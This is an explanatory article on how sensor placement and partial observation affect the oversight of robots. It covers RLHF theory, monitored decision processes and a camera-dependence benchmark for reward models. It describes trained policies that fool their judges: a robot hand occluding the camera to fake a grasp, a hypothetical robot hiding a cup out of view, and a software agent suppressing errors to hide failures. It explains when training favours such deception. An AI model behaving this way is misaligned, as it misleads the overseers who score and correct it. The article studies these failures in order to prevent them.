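# Sensor placement and instrumentation in the oversight of robots

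## Why does it matter where a robot's sensors are?

A robot's instrumentation is the set of sensors and logs that people and software use to observe, judge and record its behaviour. It includes cameras, touch and force sensors, the robot's measurements of its own joints, and the files that store these readings. The people who train or supervise a robot often have no other way to know what it did. If no sensor detects that a cup cracked, training cannot penalise the crack and the logs will not show it. Choosing and placing sensors is therefore part of overseeing a robot.

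### The robot hand of 2017

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about a training method developed with DeepMind's safety team, gives an early example. In one simulated task, a robot had to learn to grasp objects, and human evaluators judged its attempts from video. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to grasp the object without doing so.

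The training method explains how this could happen. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the research paper behind the post, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained two neural networks side by side. The policy turned a robot's observations into actions, and the reward model scored the robot's behaviour. As the robots practised in a physics simulator, the system occasionally showed a person two clips of the results, each one to two seconds long. The person marked one clip as better, called them equal, or said that they couldn't be compared.

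The reward model assigns a number to each moment of a clip. Call the totals for two clips R₁ and R₂. The system adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit people's answers as closely as possible, where the predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

The chance is one half when the two totals are equal, and it approaches one as R₁ becomes much larger than the other. Meanwhile, the policy learns to maximise predicted reward, and the next clips come from its new behaviour.

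Nothing in this loop checks whether the hand is holding the object. In a flat image, a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it. Once evaluators preferred such clips, the reward model gave them high scores and the policy produced more of them. This could happen without the policy having any model of the evaluators, as long as the misleading picture was easier to produce than a real grasp, which it probably was. The evaluators also had little time to notice the difference, since contractors in the paper's experiments spent three to five seconds on an average comparison.

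OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators estimate depth. The post mentions no change to the learning algorithm. A second camera at the side would presumably also have exposed the gap between hand and object. The post gives only this one example, with an animation and no figures, so it is good evidence that the problem can happen but doesn't show how often it does.

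In the 2017 example, people compared clips from a simulator. Today large pretrained models do much of the judging, using video of real robots, but they still depend on what the camera shows. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 114 methods of this newer kind.

### A cup and a drawer

Suppose someone tells a robot arm to put a cup in a kitchen drawer and close it.

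The state is the set of physical facts at a given moment, such as where the cup is, how far the drawer is open and how hard the robot's fingers press on the handle. It includes these facts even if no sensor measures them. An observation is the sensors' output, such as an image from a camera above the worktop together with a list of joint angles. Different states can produce the same observation. For example, once the drawer is shut, the camera image is the same whether the cup inside is whole or broken.

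The policy receives observations and sends actions, in this case commands to the arm's motors. An overseer is a person or automated monitor that evaluates the robot's behaviour and can correct or stop it. It might be someone watching a video feed with a stop button at hand, or a program that halts the arm when the force at its wrist passes a limit.

A reward model scores how well a robot carried out a task. Developers use the score to train a policy, choose between policies or monitor one in use. The reward models that Liang and colleagues survey take evidence from the attempt and a description of the task, often a sentence or an image of the goal. Some return a probability that the task succeeded, while others return a percentage of progress or a preference between two attempts.

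It is harder to judge success in robotics than in some other fields. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 150 ways of checking robot behaviour, including human judges, hand-written rules and learned models. They point out that physical tasks lack the well-defined, easy-to-apply criteria of success found in mathematics and programming. Developers often have to infer from imperfect sensor data whether, for example, a cup is where it should be.

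The policy and its judge may have different observations. In the backflip task from the 2017 post, the simulator's observations included the robot's height as a number, while the person saw only a short video. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes such differences mathematically and mentions the robot hand as an earlier case of people misinterpreting what they observed.

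### What the common sensors measure and miss

A fixed camera, which stays in one place in the room, gives a steady view of the whole workspace. Its main weakness is occlusion, which happens when the robot, an object or a person blocks the view. The robot's own arm is often the cause, because it can come between the lens and the cup it is reaching for.

A wrist camera sits on the robot's arm and moves with it. It shows the fingers and the rim of a cup at close range but not the wider scene, so it may never show a glass that the elbow knocked over. Developers often add a fixed camera for this reason. The real-robot tests in *AnyviewMeter* (2026) use one of each.

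A depth camera measures the distance to each visible surface, information that the evaluators of the robot hand lacked. It has difficulty with transparent and reflective materials, so a set-up that works well with mugs may fail with a drinking glass. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe a system called ClearGrasp that reconstructs missing depth readings and raised a two-jaw gripper's success rate on transparent objects from 12% to 72%.

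A touch sensor on a fingertip measures contact at that spot. Depending on its design, it can detect pressure, the area of contact or the start of a slip. It gives little information about contact elsewhere.

A force sensor at the wrist measures the total load passing through the wrist, so it can register that the cup has struck something. But as *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026) explains, the sensor's reading alone generally cannot show where on the gripper or tool the contact occurred, and a knock against the forearm may not register at all.

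Proprioception is a robot's measurement of its own joint angles, speeds and motor torques. It works in the dark and behind obstacles, but gives only indirect evidence about the rest of the world. If the robot's fingers stop before they fully close, that suggests something is between them, but it does not show that the object is the right cup or that the grip will hold.

### Three jobs for a sensor

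A sensor can guide the robot's actions, supply evidence to whoever judges the robot, or leave a record for people who investigate later. A sensor that suits one of these jobs may be poor at another.

Gao and colleagues cite experiments in which views from a wrist camera made learning more efficient and helped policies cope with unfamiliar conditions, provided that the views showed enough of the task. But the same camera can be nearly useless to a judge when it matters most. The judge needs the decisive view, which shows the fact that determines success or failure. While the robot is lowering the cup, that fact is the cup's position in the drawer, which the wrist camera may show very well. At the end of the task, it is whether the drawer has fully closed, and by then the arm may have turned away.

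Touch sensors can register events too brief to appear in the video a judge receives. ReSkin, a magnetic skin that Gao and colleagues describe, takes 400 readings a second. Another system in their survey uses touch or force to correct its movements 24 times a second, while a slower part of the policy plans once or twice a second. Judges may receive much less data. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model called Robometer that received eight video frames from each attempt. If a cup slipped and settled within a fraction of a second, the slip could easily fall between two of those frames, even though the robot's touch sensor had registered it and the policy had responded.

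Suppose a robot tries to pick up a cup, but its gripper closes without the cup in it. An image of the empty gripper is enough for a judge who only has to mark the attempt as failed. An investigator needs more because, as Gao and colleagues note of a similar case, the outcome doesn't show the cause. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been unsuitable, or the movement may have come too late. To choose between these explanations, an investigator needs records of the position estimate, the commands and the time of each.

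A log can also record a mistake. If the software writes "cup held" whenever it commands the fingers to close, the entry is evidence only that the command was sent. Gao and colleagues recommend making such an entry only after images, gripper readings or contact data confirm the grasp.

### Failures of seeing and failures of reading

A judge can get a robot's behaviour wrong because the sensors and logs never captured the evidence (a failure of seeing) or because a person or a reward model misjudged evidence that was captured (a failure of reading). As a rough test, the failure was one of reading if a careful person with the complete recordings and plenty of time could have reached the right verdict.

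By this test, the 2017 robot hand was mainly a failure of seeing, because the picture gave evaluators too little information about depth. The classification is not entirely clean, since Christiano and colleagues let evaluators say that they could not compare two clips, and the system left those pairs out of the training data. An evaluator who noticed that the view was ambiguous could have used this option.

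In experiments by Luo and colleagues, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and Robometer supplied the reward. The images showed which drawer moved, but Robometer misread them, scoring an attempt that opened the upper drawer as highly as one that opened the middle drawer. Training with this reward raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. On a physical arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials before this training to 24.2% after it. Another camera would probably have added little, but changing how the system computed the score did help. The system scored each attempt again on altered images, in which the objects that the instruction did not name were back in their starting positions.

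Researchers can measure the two failures separately if they label the evidence as well as the outcome. Liang and colleagues did this for 1,117 videos of real robots, with up to three cameras on each attempt. Their annotators recorded whether each condition of the task held at a given moment and whether each camera view showed enough to judge the task. More than a third of the single views gave partial or insufficient evidence, though insufficient views were rare.

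None of the 27 evaluators in the study could report that the decisive view was missing, whereas the contractors in 2017 could at least decline to compare. These evaluators return an ordinary-looking answer whether or not the camera showed the relevant fact, so a user cannot tell from the score alone which kind of failure might have affected it.

Some cases are borderline. If a camera filmed the cup slipping but none of the frames that reached the reward model showed it, the mistake counts as a failure of reading while the full video exists, because someone can still check it. If the system discarded the other frames as they arrived, the effect is the same as if the camera had pointed elsewhere.

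Failures of reading and failures of seeing need different remedies. Better training examples or more time per judgment can reduce failures of reading. They cannot recover a fact that left no trace in the data, though a reward model may still guess correctly because most attempts of that kind succeed. Fixing a failure of seeing requires adding or moving a sensor, changing the scene (as OpenAI did with its white lines), or keeping more of the data the sensors already produce. If the cup tips over and breaks as the drawer closes, no reward model, however good, could find the damage in images taken from above the worktop, but a small camera inside the drawer might show it.

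## When does feedback from partial observations reward the wrong behaviour?

Training on partial observations rewards the wrong behaviour when a worse policy produces observations that the judge scores higher on average. Missing information alone doesn't cause this. If a camera never shows scratches on a cup, but the robot scratches it equally often under every policy, then every score is too high by the same amount and training still picks the best policy. Training can go wrong when the robot's behaviour changes how much the sensors miss.

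Lang and colleagues illustrate their theory with software agents, such as an assistant that installs packages while a person judges it from a log file. They ran no experiments with robots, but the theory requires only states, observations and beliefs, so it also applies to a robot arm observed by a camera.

### What training maximises

An attempt is a sequence of states s. A reward function R gives each state a value, and the return G(s) adds up those values, usually counting later ones for less. A policy π produces some attempts more often than others, and its true value J(π) is the average return over the attempts it produces. If a judge sees everything, their comparisons between attempts are enough to find the best policy, because unlimited comparisons would determine G up to an added constant.

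Now suppose the judge sees only what the sensors report. The observation function O turns the states of an attempt into a sequence of observations, o = O(s). Several different attempts can give the same o, so the judge needs a belief, B(s′ | o), which is the probability they assign to each attempt s′ that might lie behind the observations. They score the attempt by its average return under that belief:

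G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all possible attempts s′.

This is the return as it appears to the judge. When the judge compares two clips, the probability of choosing each one follows much the same formula as in the 2017 method, with these apparent returns in place of the real ones.

The standard training algorithm makes no allowance for the difference. It treats each choice as a judgment of what actually happened, so with enough comparisons it recovers G_obs instead of G. The policy then learns to maximise

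J_obs(π) = the average of G_obs over the attempts that π produces.

The proof assumes that observation is deterministic, so a given state always produces the same reading. It also assumes that judges average over their beliefs and choose accordingly, which people do only roughly. Lang and colleagues consider this second assumption optimistic because they expect real judges to cause problems at least as bad.

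### The cup behind the cabinet

Suppose the robot arm has to put a cup in a drawer while one fixed camera faces the cabinet. The numbers here are invented. When the robot honestly tries to place the cup, it succeeds 60% of the time, for a return of 1, and otherwise drops the cup in plain view, for a return of 0. It can also push the cup behind the cabinet and shut the drawer, for a return of −1 because someone has to retrieve the cup. On camera, this looks the same as success because the drawer is closed and no cup is visible.

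Suppose a judge who sees this picture thinks there is a 90% chance that the cup is in the drawer and a 10% chance that it is behind the cabinet. The judge then scores the picture 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, wherever the cup actually is. Honest placing gets that score only 60% of the time, so it averages 0.48, while hiding the cup gets it every time. Training therefore favours hiding, although the true values are 0.6 for honest placing and −1 for hiding.

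This can happen even when the judge is careful. A confidence of 90% would be exactly right if the robot hid the cup in one attempt out of sixteen and honestly tried to place it in the others. Hiding still earns more reward because it never produces a visible failure.

Suppose we now add a camera inside the drawer that gives a clear view in a fraction c of episodes (attempts at the task). The judge gives the true return in those episodes and scores the rest as before.

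| | Honest placing | Hiding the cup |
|---|---|---|
| True value, J | 0.6 | −1 |
| Apparent value, J_obs, front camera only | 0.48 | 0.8 |
| Apparent value, J_obs, with the drawer camera | 0.48 + 0.12c | 0.8 − 1.8c |

The two apparent values are equal at c = 0.32 / 1.92 = 1/6. Honest placing scores higher once the drawer camera has a clear view in more than one episode in six. The threshold is low because getting caught drops the score from 0.8 to −1.

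How often the camera needs a clear view also depends on how well the robot can do the task honestly. If honest placing worked 90% of the time, a clear view in about 4% of episodes would be enough. If it worked only 10% of the time, as it might early in training, about 40% would be needed. A camera that is adequate for a skilled policy may therefore be inadequate for an unskilled one, and the robot may learn to hide cups before it can become skilled at placing them.

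All of this assumes the policy cannot predict which episodes the drawer camera will capture. If the camera worked only in daylight, the policy could place cups honestly by day and hide them at night. With equal numbers of day and night episodes, the judge would rate this above constant honesty (0.7 against 0.54), but its true value would be −0.2.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues describe such policies by the errors they cause. An attempt's overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it does not. Its underestimation error is the amount by which its apparent return falls below its true return, or zero if it does not. E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are the averages of these two errors over a policy's attempts. Hiding the cup has an E⁺ of 1.8 and an E⁻ of zero. Honest placing has an E⁺ of zero and an E⁻ of 0.12, because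 the judge gives a real success 0.8 instead of 1.

A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if both its E⁺ and its J_obs are higher. It looks better partly because the judge overrates it more. The definition does not depend on intentions.

A policy shows overjustification if it reduces the judge's undue pessimism (a lower E⁻) but performs worse (a lower true value J). A robot might do this by slowly turning every cup in front of the camera before putting it away, if the time this took mattered more than reassuring the judge.

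Theorem 4.5 connects these definitions to training. Take a truly optimal policy π* that does not maximise J_obs, and a policy π*_obs that maximises J_obs but is not truly optimal. If observation is deterministic, π*_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with π*. The proof rests on an identity that holds for every policy:

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

Going from π* to π*_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side goes up. The right side can go up only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls.

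By these definitions, hiding the cup counts as both, since it also removes the underestimation of 0.12. So a policy can meet the definition of overjustification without showing the judge anything useful.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem in terms of the evaluation error, J_obs − J. A truly worse policy can score highest only if its evaluation error exceeds the best policy's by at least the difference in their true returns. This sets a lower limit on the difference in error, but the theorem does not give the size of the errors. In the cup example, the difference in error is 1.92 and the loss in true return is 1.6.

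The main example in Lang and colleagues' paper has the same structure as the cup. An agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics processors. Success with CUDA is worth 10 and failure −5. The agent can also run the installation with error messages suppressed, and a failure hidden in this way costs a further r. If the log mentions only the driver, the person reading it assigns a probability p_hide to a hidden failure, and otherwise assumes that the agent stopped after the driver. Provided the installation succeeds often enough to be worth trying, training favours suppressing the errors whenever

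p_hide < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 5, the agent would stop doing it only if the person thought a hidden failure was more likely than not. In the simulations, the learned behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts.

In a second example, the agent can install the NumPy package silently or with a long log that the user does not want to read. The agent learns to produce the long log if the judge is too suspicious of silence, and to skip the installation if the judge is too trusting.

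Checking for inflated scores would not catch every case. Lang and colleagues construct one in which the learned policy chooses an action that is better than it looks but still the wrong choice. The policy rejects the best action because it produces the same observation as a very bad one. Similarly, a robot could avoid a good way of handling a cup because it resembled a dangerous one on camera.

### What a correct model of the judge can recover

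If training goes wrong because the learning system doesn't account for the judge's partial view, an obvious remedy is to model that view. Suppose the system knows the judge's belief B exactly. How much can it then learn about the true return G from the judge's choices?

Treat B as a matrix that converts a list of true returns, one for each possible attempt, into a list of apparent returns, one for each possible sequence of observations. A second matrix, Γ, converts a reward for each state into a return for each attempt. The judge's choices depend on G only through the product B·G. If B·G′ = 0 for some list of returns G′, then a judge whose values were G + G′ would make exactly the same choices as one whose values were G. The lists with this property form the kernel of B, written ker B. To matter, G′ must also be a list that some reward function could produce, which means that it lies in the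 image of Γ, written im Γ. Theorem 5.2 states that the choices determine G up to an added constant and an element of

ker B ∩ im Γ.

Lang and colleagues call this set the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the choices are as informative about G as they would be with full observation.

With only the front camera, the judge's scores in the cup example fit more than one set of returns. The true returns are 1 for a cup in the drawer, 0 for a dropped cup and −1 for a cup behind the cabinet. The judge would give the same scores if the returns were 0.8, 0 and 0.8, or if they were 0, 0 and 8, in which case hiding the cup would be the best thing the robot could do. More comparisons would not help, but an occasional clear view from the drawer camera would, as long as the learning system also assumed that the cup's value does not depend on whether the camera could see it.

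Lang and colleagues tested the remedy in four cases, two from each software example, using a simulated person whose beliefs and choice probabilities the learning system knew exactly. Standard training missed the optimal policy in all four, while training that modelled the partial view found it in three. It failed in a CUDA case where the feedback was too ambiguous to rule out the wrong policy. The other CUDA case was also ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attributed its success to luck. The main evidence that the method works therefore comes from the two NumPy cases, which had no ambiguity, and these are a proof of concept on very small problems.

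The method can also be unsafe when ambiguity remains, because some return functions that fit the feedback can lead to worse policies than maximising J_obs would. Without ambiguity, small errors in the assumed B cause only small errors in the inferred G.

However, nobody could write down a real person's beliefs about every possible sequence of states. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace them with beliefs about features, such as whether the robot hand of 2017 is holding its object. If a person approves of a clip because they wrongly think the hand is holding the object, the system can count the approval in favour of grasping rather than whatever the hand did. The ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs about the different observations cover, in a linear-algebra sense, all the combinations of features that can occur. Lang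 and Forré accept that exact models are unrealistic and suggest building approximate ones from large pretrained models, a proposal they call preliminary.

The inferred G is also harder to apply on a physical robot, because it assigns values to states, and Lang and colleagues assume that the policy observes the state in full. In a simulator, software can look up where the cup is and apply G, but in a kitchen a sensor has to detect the cup first. Learning that people dislike cups behind cabinets is of limited use if no sensor can detect a cup there.

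### Comparing two sets of sensors

A developer who can't observe everything may still want to know whether one set of sensors is better than another. Under the standard criterion, which comes from the statistician David Blackwell, one set is at least as informative as another if someone could generate the second set's readings from the first's without looking at the world again.

To write this down, describe a set of sensors by a table E with a row for each state and a column for each possible reading. Each entry is the probability of that reading in that state. The set E is at least as informative as E′ if

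E′ = E · M

for some table M with no negative entries, whose rows each add up to one. M is a recipe for turning one reading into another, possibly with some randomness. It might blur an image or throw part of it away. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) uses this condition to compare a sensor's high-resolution and low-resolution modes. A full video likewise ranks above eight frames taken from it, because anyone with the video can extract the frames.

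Blackwell's theorem explains why the definition is useful. When the condition holds, a person can choose the better source without specifying what they want to achieve or how likely each state is (*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order*, 2017). The converse is also true, though harder to prove. If one source is at least as good for every purpose, then the recipe M exists. It follows that adding noise to a signal makes it less informative, and that seeing X and Y together is more informative than seeing X alone. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives these two rules as requirements for any sensible ranking.

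So the front camera and the drawer camera together rank above either one alone. But neither camera ranks above the other, because the front camera cannot distinguish a cup in the drawer from a cup behind the cabinet, and the drawer camera cannot distinguish a dropped cup from a hidden one. Pairs of sensors that cannot be ranked are common. *New Sufficient Conditions for Lower Bounding the Optimal Policy of a POMDP* (2018) gives an example of two noisy sensors that Blackwell's ordering also leaves unranked, one more accurate at the ends of a scale and the other more accurate in the middle.

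A developer choosing between unranked sensors has to say what they are for. The drawer camera alone would be enough for training the cup policy if it always had a clear view, because it separates success from both kinds of failure and only honest placing produces success. Someone who had to find the missing cup would also want the front camera.

The ordering also assumes that the judge makes the best use of the information they receive, but a hurried person with four video feeds may not. It also treats the sensors as fixed, but a robot may be able to change what they report. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) applies a similar comparison to actions. It counts an action as interference if another available action would give the person a more informative signal.

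### When the reward is missing instead of wrong

So far the judge has scored every attempt, including those they could not see properly. A monitored Markov decision process instead allows a reward to be marked as missing. An ordinary Markov decision process, the usual model of reinforcement learning, has states, actions and a reward after each action. The monitored version adds a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the learner sees the reward. After each action the learner receives either the true reward or the symbol ⊥, meaning "unobserved". The true reward counts towards the learner's goal even when it is unobserved.

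The monitor can have its own states, and using it can carry a penalty. In an example from *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024), an agent in a corridor can collect a small coin nearby or a large coin at the far end, but it sees a coin's value only if it has first accepted a penalty to press a button. Many learning algorithms explore by assuming that untested options are good until the rewards show otherwise. Here such an agent keeps taking the small coin without pressing the button, because the small coin is closer and the agent never sees a reward that would correct its optimism. Parisi and colleagues' method instead sends the agent to whatever it has tried least. The method converges on an optimal policy as long as the agent can keep reaching every situation and can see each reward under at least some conditions.

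Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, study rewards that the agent can never observe. In their example, one option leads to a snake, another to gold bars, and a third to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent can never see which. No amount of experience can show whether the third option is best, so they call such problems unsolvable. The agent can still learn the policy that does best if every permanently hidden reward has its lowest possible value. In the example, that policy takes the gold, so the agent misses the treasure chest if the third option leads to it. Their algorithm finds such policies within a number of steps that they can bound in advance, the first guarantee of this kind for these problems.

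A learner can sometimes do better by predicting the rewards it doesn't see. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, simulated a robot that waters eight plants on a ten-by-ten grid. It earned 1 for watering a dry plant, lost 1 for watering a wet one and lost 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. It also lost 0.2 whenever it asked to see the reward. One version trained a reward model on the rewards it had seen and used the model's predictions in place of those it hadn't. It soon learned to water the plants properly and stopped asking. Another version, which treated unseen rewards as zero, kept asking at every step.

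The reward model also did nearly as well as possible in some settings that are formally unsolvable, because it could generalise from monitored situations to unmonitored ones. In other settings it generalised wrongly and the robot misbehaved. To address this, Mohammedalamen and Bowling train several reward models and optimise the policy against the few under which it does worst, which makes the robot more cautious where the models disagree. If no reward is ever visible, any policy could be the best one, and they call the problem hopeless.

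These results depend on a truthful monitor, one that reports either the correct reward or ⊥, never a wrong number. The judge in the cup example isn't truthful in this sense because it gives 0.8 to a hidden cup, and neither is any reward model that returns an ordinary score when the decisive view is missing. If the system instead recorded ⊥ whenever the drawer was closed and its contents unseen, the robot would gain no advantage from hiding the cup unobserved. In principle, any regular supply of clear views would then be enough for it to learn that hiding is worse, and the one-in-six threshold would no longer apply. The robot would still need a way to tell where the cup had gone, since these models assume that the learner observes the state even when it cannot see the reward.

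### A judge who knows the policy

The main objection to the cup calculation is that it assumed the judge's belief was fixed. A judge who knew that this robot hides cups would not be 90% confident on seeing a closed drawer.

Lang and colleagues prove a version of this point. If the judge knows the exact policy and how the environment works, and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, then J_obs(π) = J(π) for every policy. A policy that always hid the cup would get −1, and honest placing would get 0.6. They add that such a judge could give correct feedback without observing anything, by calculating the policy's average return directly.

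That is also why the result is of little practical help. The judge has to recompute their belief for each policy, which requires knowing the policy. Nobody can learn it by inspecting the weights of a large neural network or by watching the front camera's footage.

A weaker form of the objection is more realistic. Perhaps the judge knows only how often the robot hides cups. Suppose it does so in a share m of its attempts and places the cup honestly in the rest. A judge who knows m and sees a closed drawer should believe that the cup is inside with probability

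0.6(1 − m) / (0.6(1 − m) + m).

This belief is correct on average, but it gives an honest success and a hidden cup the same score because they produce the same picture. When m is below 3/8, that score is above zero, and hiding is more rewarding than honest placing because it gets the score every time. When m is above 3/8, the score is negative, and dropping the cup on purpose in front of the camera, which scores zero, is more rewarding than either hiding or honest placing.

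Lang and colleagues give a general example with this structure, in which the right action is never optimal, however the judge chooses between the observations. Training favours the action that always produces the ambiguous picture if the judge prefers that picture to the visible failure, and it favours failing if the judge prefers the visible failure.

Economists have studied a similar problem in the theory of moral hazard, where an employer pays a worker whose actions are hidden. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (Xia, 2025) uses a model in which the employer knows what each action would cost the worker and can design the contract around the action they want, but the pay can depend only on the signal the employer receives. If two outcomes always produce the same signal, no contract can pay more for one than for the other, however well the employer understands the worker.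 Similarly, if two robot behaviours always produce the same sensor readings, feedback based on those readings cannot reward one more than the other, even if the designer can predict which one the robot will choose.

A judge who does not know the policy could instead assume the worst, as Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021) do for safety monitors in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*. In their example, an aircraft about to land tracks a vehicle near the runway with an imperfect sensor, and the monitor calculates the highest risk under any possible behaviour of the vehicle, given the readings so far. This makes sense for deciding whether to abort a landing, but as a training signal it would bring back the problem with the suspicious judge. Every closed drawer would score −1, so the robot would again do best by dropping the cup.

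Li and colleagues point out that hand-written models of a judge's beliefs do not carry over to open-ended tasks. They give the judge more evidence by training a second model to read the agent's full record and expose deception. A separate verifier checks each accusation before the agent loses any reward. In tests with language models, this reduced deception in a role-playing task by 26% more than the strongest alternative. The method suits software agents because all their actions leave a record, even if the original judge didn't examine it. A robot's record contains only what its sensors captured. If the log includes joint angles, a monitor might detect that the arm reached past the drawer towards the back of the cabinet. If it contains only the final image from the front camera, the monitor has no more evidence than the first judge did.

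## How much does a reward model's verdict depend on the camera?

In one attempt that Liang and colleagues studied, a robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes the drawer. The front camera shows every step, but the wrist camera faces the front of the drawer and never shows the opener going in. Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, gave the attempt a final score of 1.00 (complete) from the front video and 0.04 from the wrist video. PRIMO-R1, a model built to judge robot tasks, scored the same two videos 1.00 and 0.33.

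Both videos show the same attempt by the robot. If a developer had installed only the wrist camera, a reward based on these scores would have discouraged a correct way to do the task. RRM-Bench-1K, the benchmark that contains this attempt, measures how much the camera affects such verdicts.

### A test that changes only the camera

The benchmark's 1,117 videos come from RoboChallenge, a platform that runs learned policies on real robots. They cover 52 tasks and five kinds of robot, three with one arm and two with two. The failures occurred as the policies attempted the tasks, and none were staged.

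A program computed a task score over time from the annotators' record of which conditions held. For example, the score rises when the robot puts a book on the shelf and falls if it later knocks the book off. The annotators used whichever cameras showed each condition, so a placement that the wrist camera missed still counts in the task score. They rated 715 videos as sufficient evidence, 374 as partial and 28 as insufficient.

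For the paired test, Liang and colleagues matched each of 347 videos with reduced views (all but six of them partial) to a sufficient view of the same attempt. The robot's behaviour and the correct answers are the same in both, so only the camera differs.

The test looks at one-second steps in which the task score changed, and checks whether the evaluator's score moved in the same direction. Simple accuracy would be misleading because 90.2% of these changes are rises. Liang and colleagues therefore use Macro-F1, which gives rises and falls equal weight. For falls, precision is the share of the evaluator's reported falls that really happened, and recall is the share of real falls that it reported. The two combine into

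F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for falls and rises. An evaluator that reported progress at every step would score 0.949 on rises and zero on falls, for a Macro-F1 of 0.474 across the benchmark.

The 27 evaluators are 19 specialised reward models, seven general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Jev 1.14, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The paired test includes the 26 that can score progress from a single camera. The general-purpose models received all the frames of a video in order and estimated how complete the task was in each frame. Some of the results are below.

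| Evaluator | Macro-F1, sufficient view | Macro-F1, reduced view | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RynnValue-8B | 0.570 | 0.441 | −0.129 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.466 | 0.337 | −0.129 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.559 | 0.491 | −0.068 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.618 | 0.557 | −0.061 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.582 | 0.527 | −0.055 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.560 | 0.531 | −0.029 |
| SOLE-R1-8B | 0.494 | 0.498 | +0.004 |
| LRM-8B (Progress) | 0.158 | 0.215 | +0.057 |

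The reduced view lowered the scores of 24 of the 26 evaluators, and 15 of them lost at least 0.04. These losses are substantial because few evaluators score far above 0.474 to begin with. RynnValue-8B, which estimates the time left until a task is complete, scored well above 0.474 with a sufficient view and below it with a reduced one.

A small change in score does not necessarily mean that an evaluator copes well with a poor view. LRM-8B scored slightly higher on reduced views, but its accuracy was already low, because its output stays the same in 73% of the steps where the task score changes.

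Models can misread a scene even when the camera shows enough to judge it. In 54 cases in the benchmark, the task score decreased after an object was placed in the wrong location. General-purpose models detected between 4% and 35% of these decreases when they compared the frames before and after, and at most 6% when they scored whole sequences. A wrong placement looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the location against the instruction.

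Ranking finished attempts is easier than scoring one in progress. In 28 tasks where some attempts got further than others, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. A reward model can therefore be good enough to choose the best of several recordings but still give poor feedback during an attempt.

### When no view shows the task

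Twenty-two of the videos contain no evidence about the task. The evaluators should have abstained on these, but none of them could.

Liang and colleagues also showed the general-purpose models pairs of frames one second apart and asked whether the later frame showed the task closer to completion. On the videos with no evidence, six of the seven models still reported progress in 55% to 99% of the steps tested, and Jev 1.14 did so in 96%.

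This result partly reflects the prompt, which required an answer of +1 or −1 and told the models to pick the better-supported direction if the evidence was ambiguous. A person under the same instructions would also have had to guess. The experiment shows what happens when a system cannot abstain, but it does not test whether these models would abstain sensibly if they could.

When the same models scored whole sequences, they gave nearly constant scores on the videos with no evidence, reporting rises in at most 7.2% of the steps. Nearly constant scores are closer to the right response, but the benchmark counts them as errors because the task was progressing out of view. Liang and colleagues recommend scoring such videos separately. Otherwise, a developer who chose a reward model by its Macro-F1 could pick one that guesses.

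A constant score is also a poor substitute for abstaining, because during training an unchanging low score looks the same as a verdict that the robot has achieved nothing. An explicit "cannot tell" would let the training system request another view or treat the reward as missing, as in the monitored decision processes of Parisi and colleagues.

Some existing reward models have part of this ability. ProgressLM can label a question unanswerable, but this label indicates a mismatch with a reference demonstration rather than a missing view. WARP-RM predicts a range of progress values instead of a single number, and RARM gives less weight to uncertain matches. Liang and colleagues say that no one has tested whether either model's confidence falls when the camera misses the relevant fact. They suggest training reward models with varying sets of cameras, sometimes leaving out the decisive view,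 and using labels like theirs to check the results.

Abstaining on every reduced view in the benchmark would leave 36% of the videos without a verdict, even though most of those views are partial and still contain useful evidence. An evaluator could use that evidence by judging each condition of the task separately. For the wrist video of the drawer, it could report that the drawer is closed but mark whether the opener is inside as undetermined.

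There is no comparable result for people, because all 27 evaluators are models. People did label the videos, but they could consult every camera that filmed an attempt, so we can't tell from their labels how often someone with only the reduced view would misjudge the attempt or decline to answer. The paired videos would be well suited to testing this. Until someone does, developers have little basis for assuming that a human overseer with one poor view would do much better than a model, especially since human evaluators with a single view misjudged the robot hand in 2017.

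### When a second camera helps

Another camera may show a decisive fact that the main camera misses. Five of the evaluators in the benchmark (SOLE-R1 and four versions of a model called Robo-Dopamine) have separate inputs for different cameras. On attempts filmed by three cameras, using the extra inputs raised Macro-F1 by 0.072 to 0.101 for the Robo-Dopamine versions and by 0.048 for SOLE-R1. All five did better with a reduced view as the main input and other cameras in the remaining inputs than with a sufficient view alone, apparently because the other cameras showed what the main view hid.

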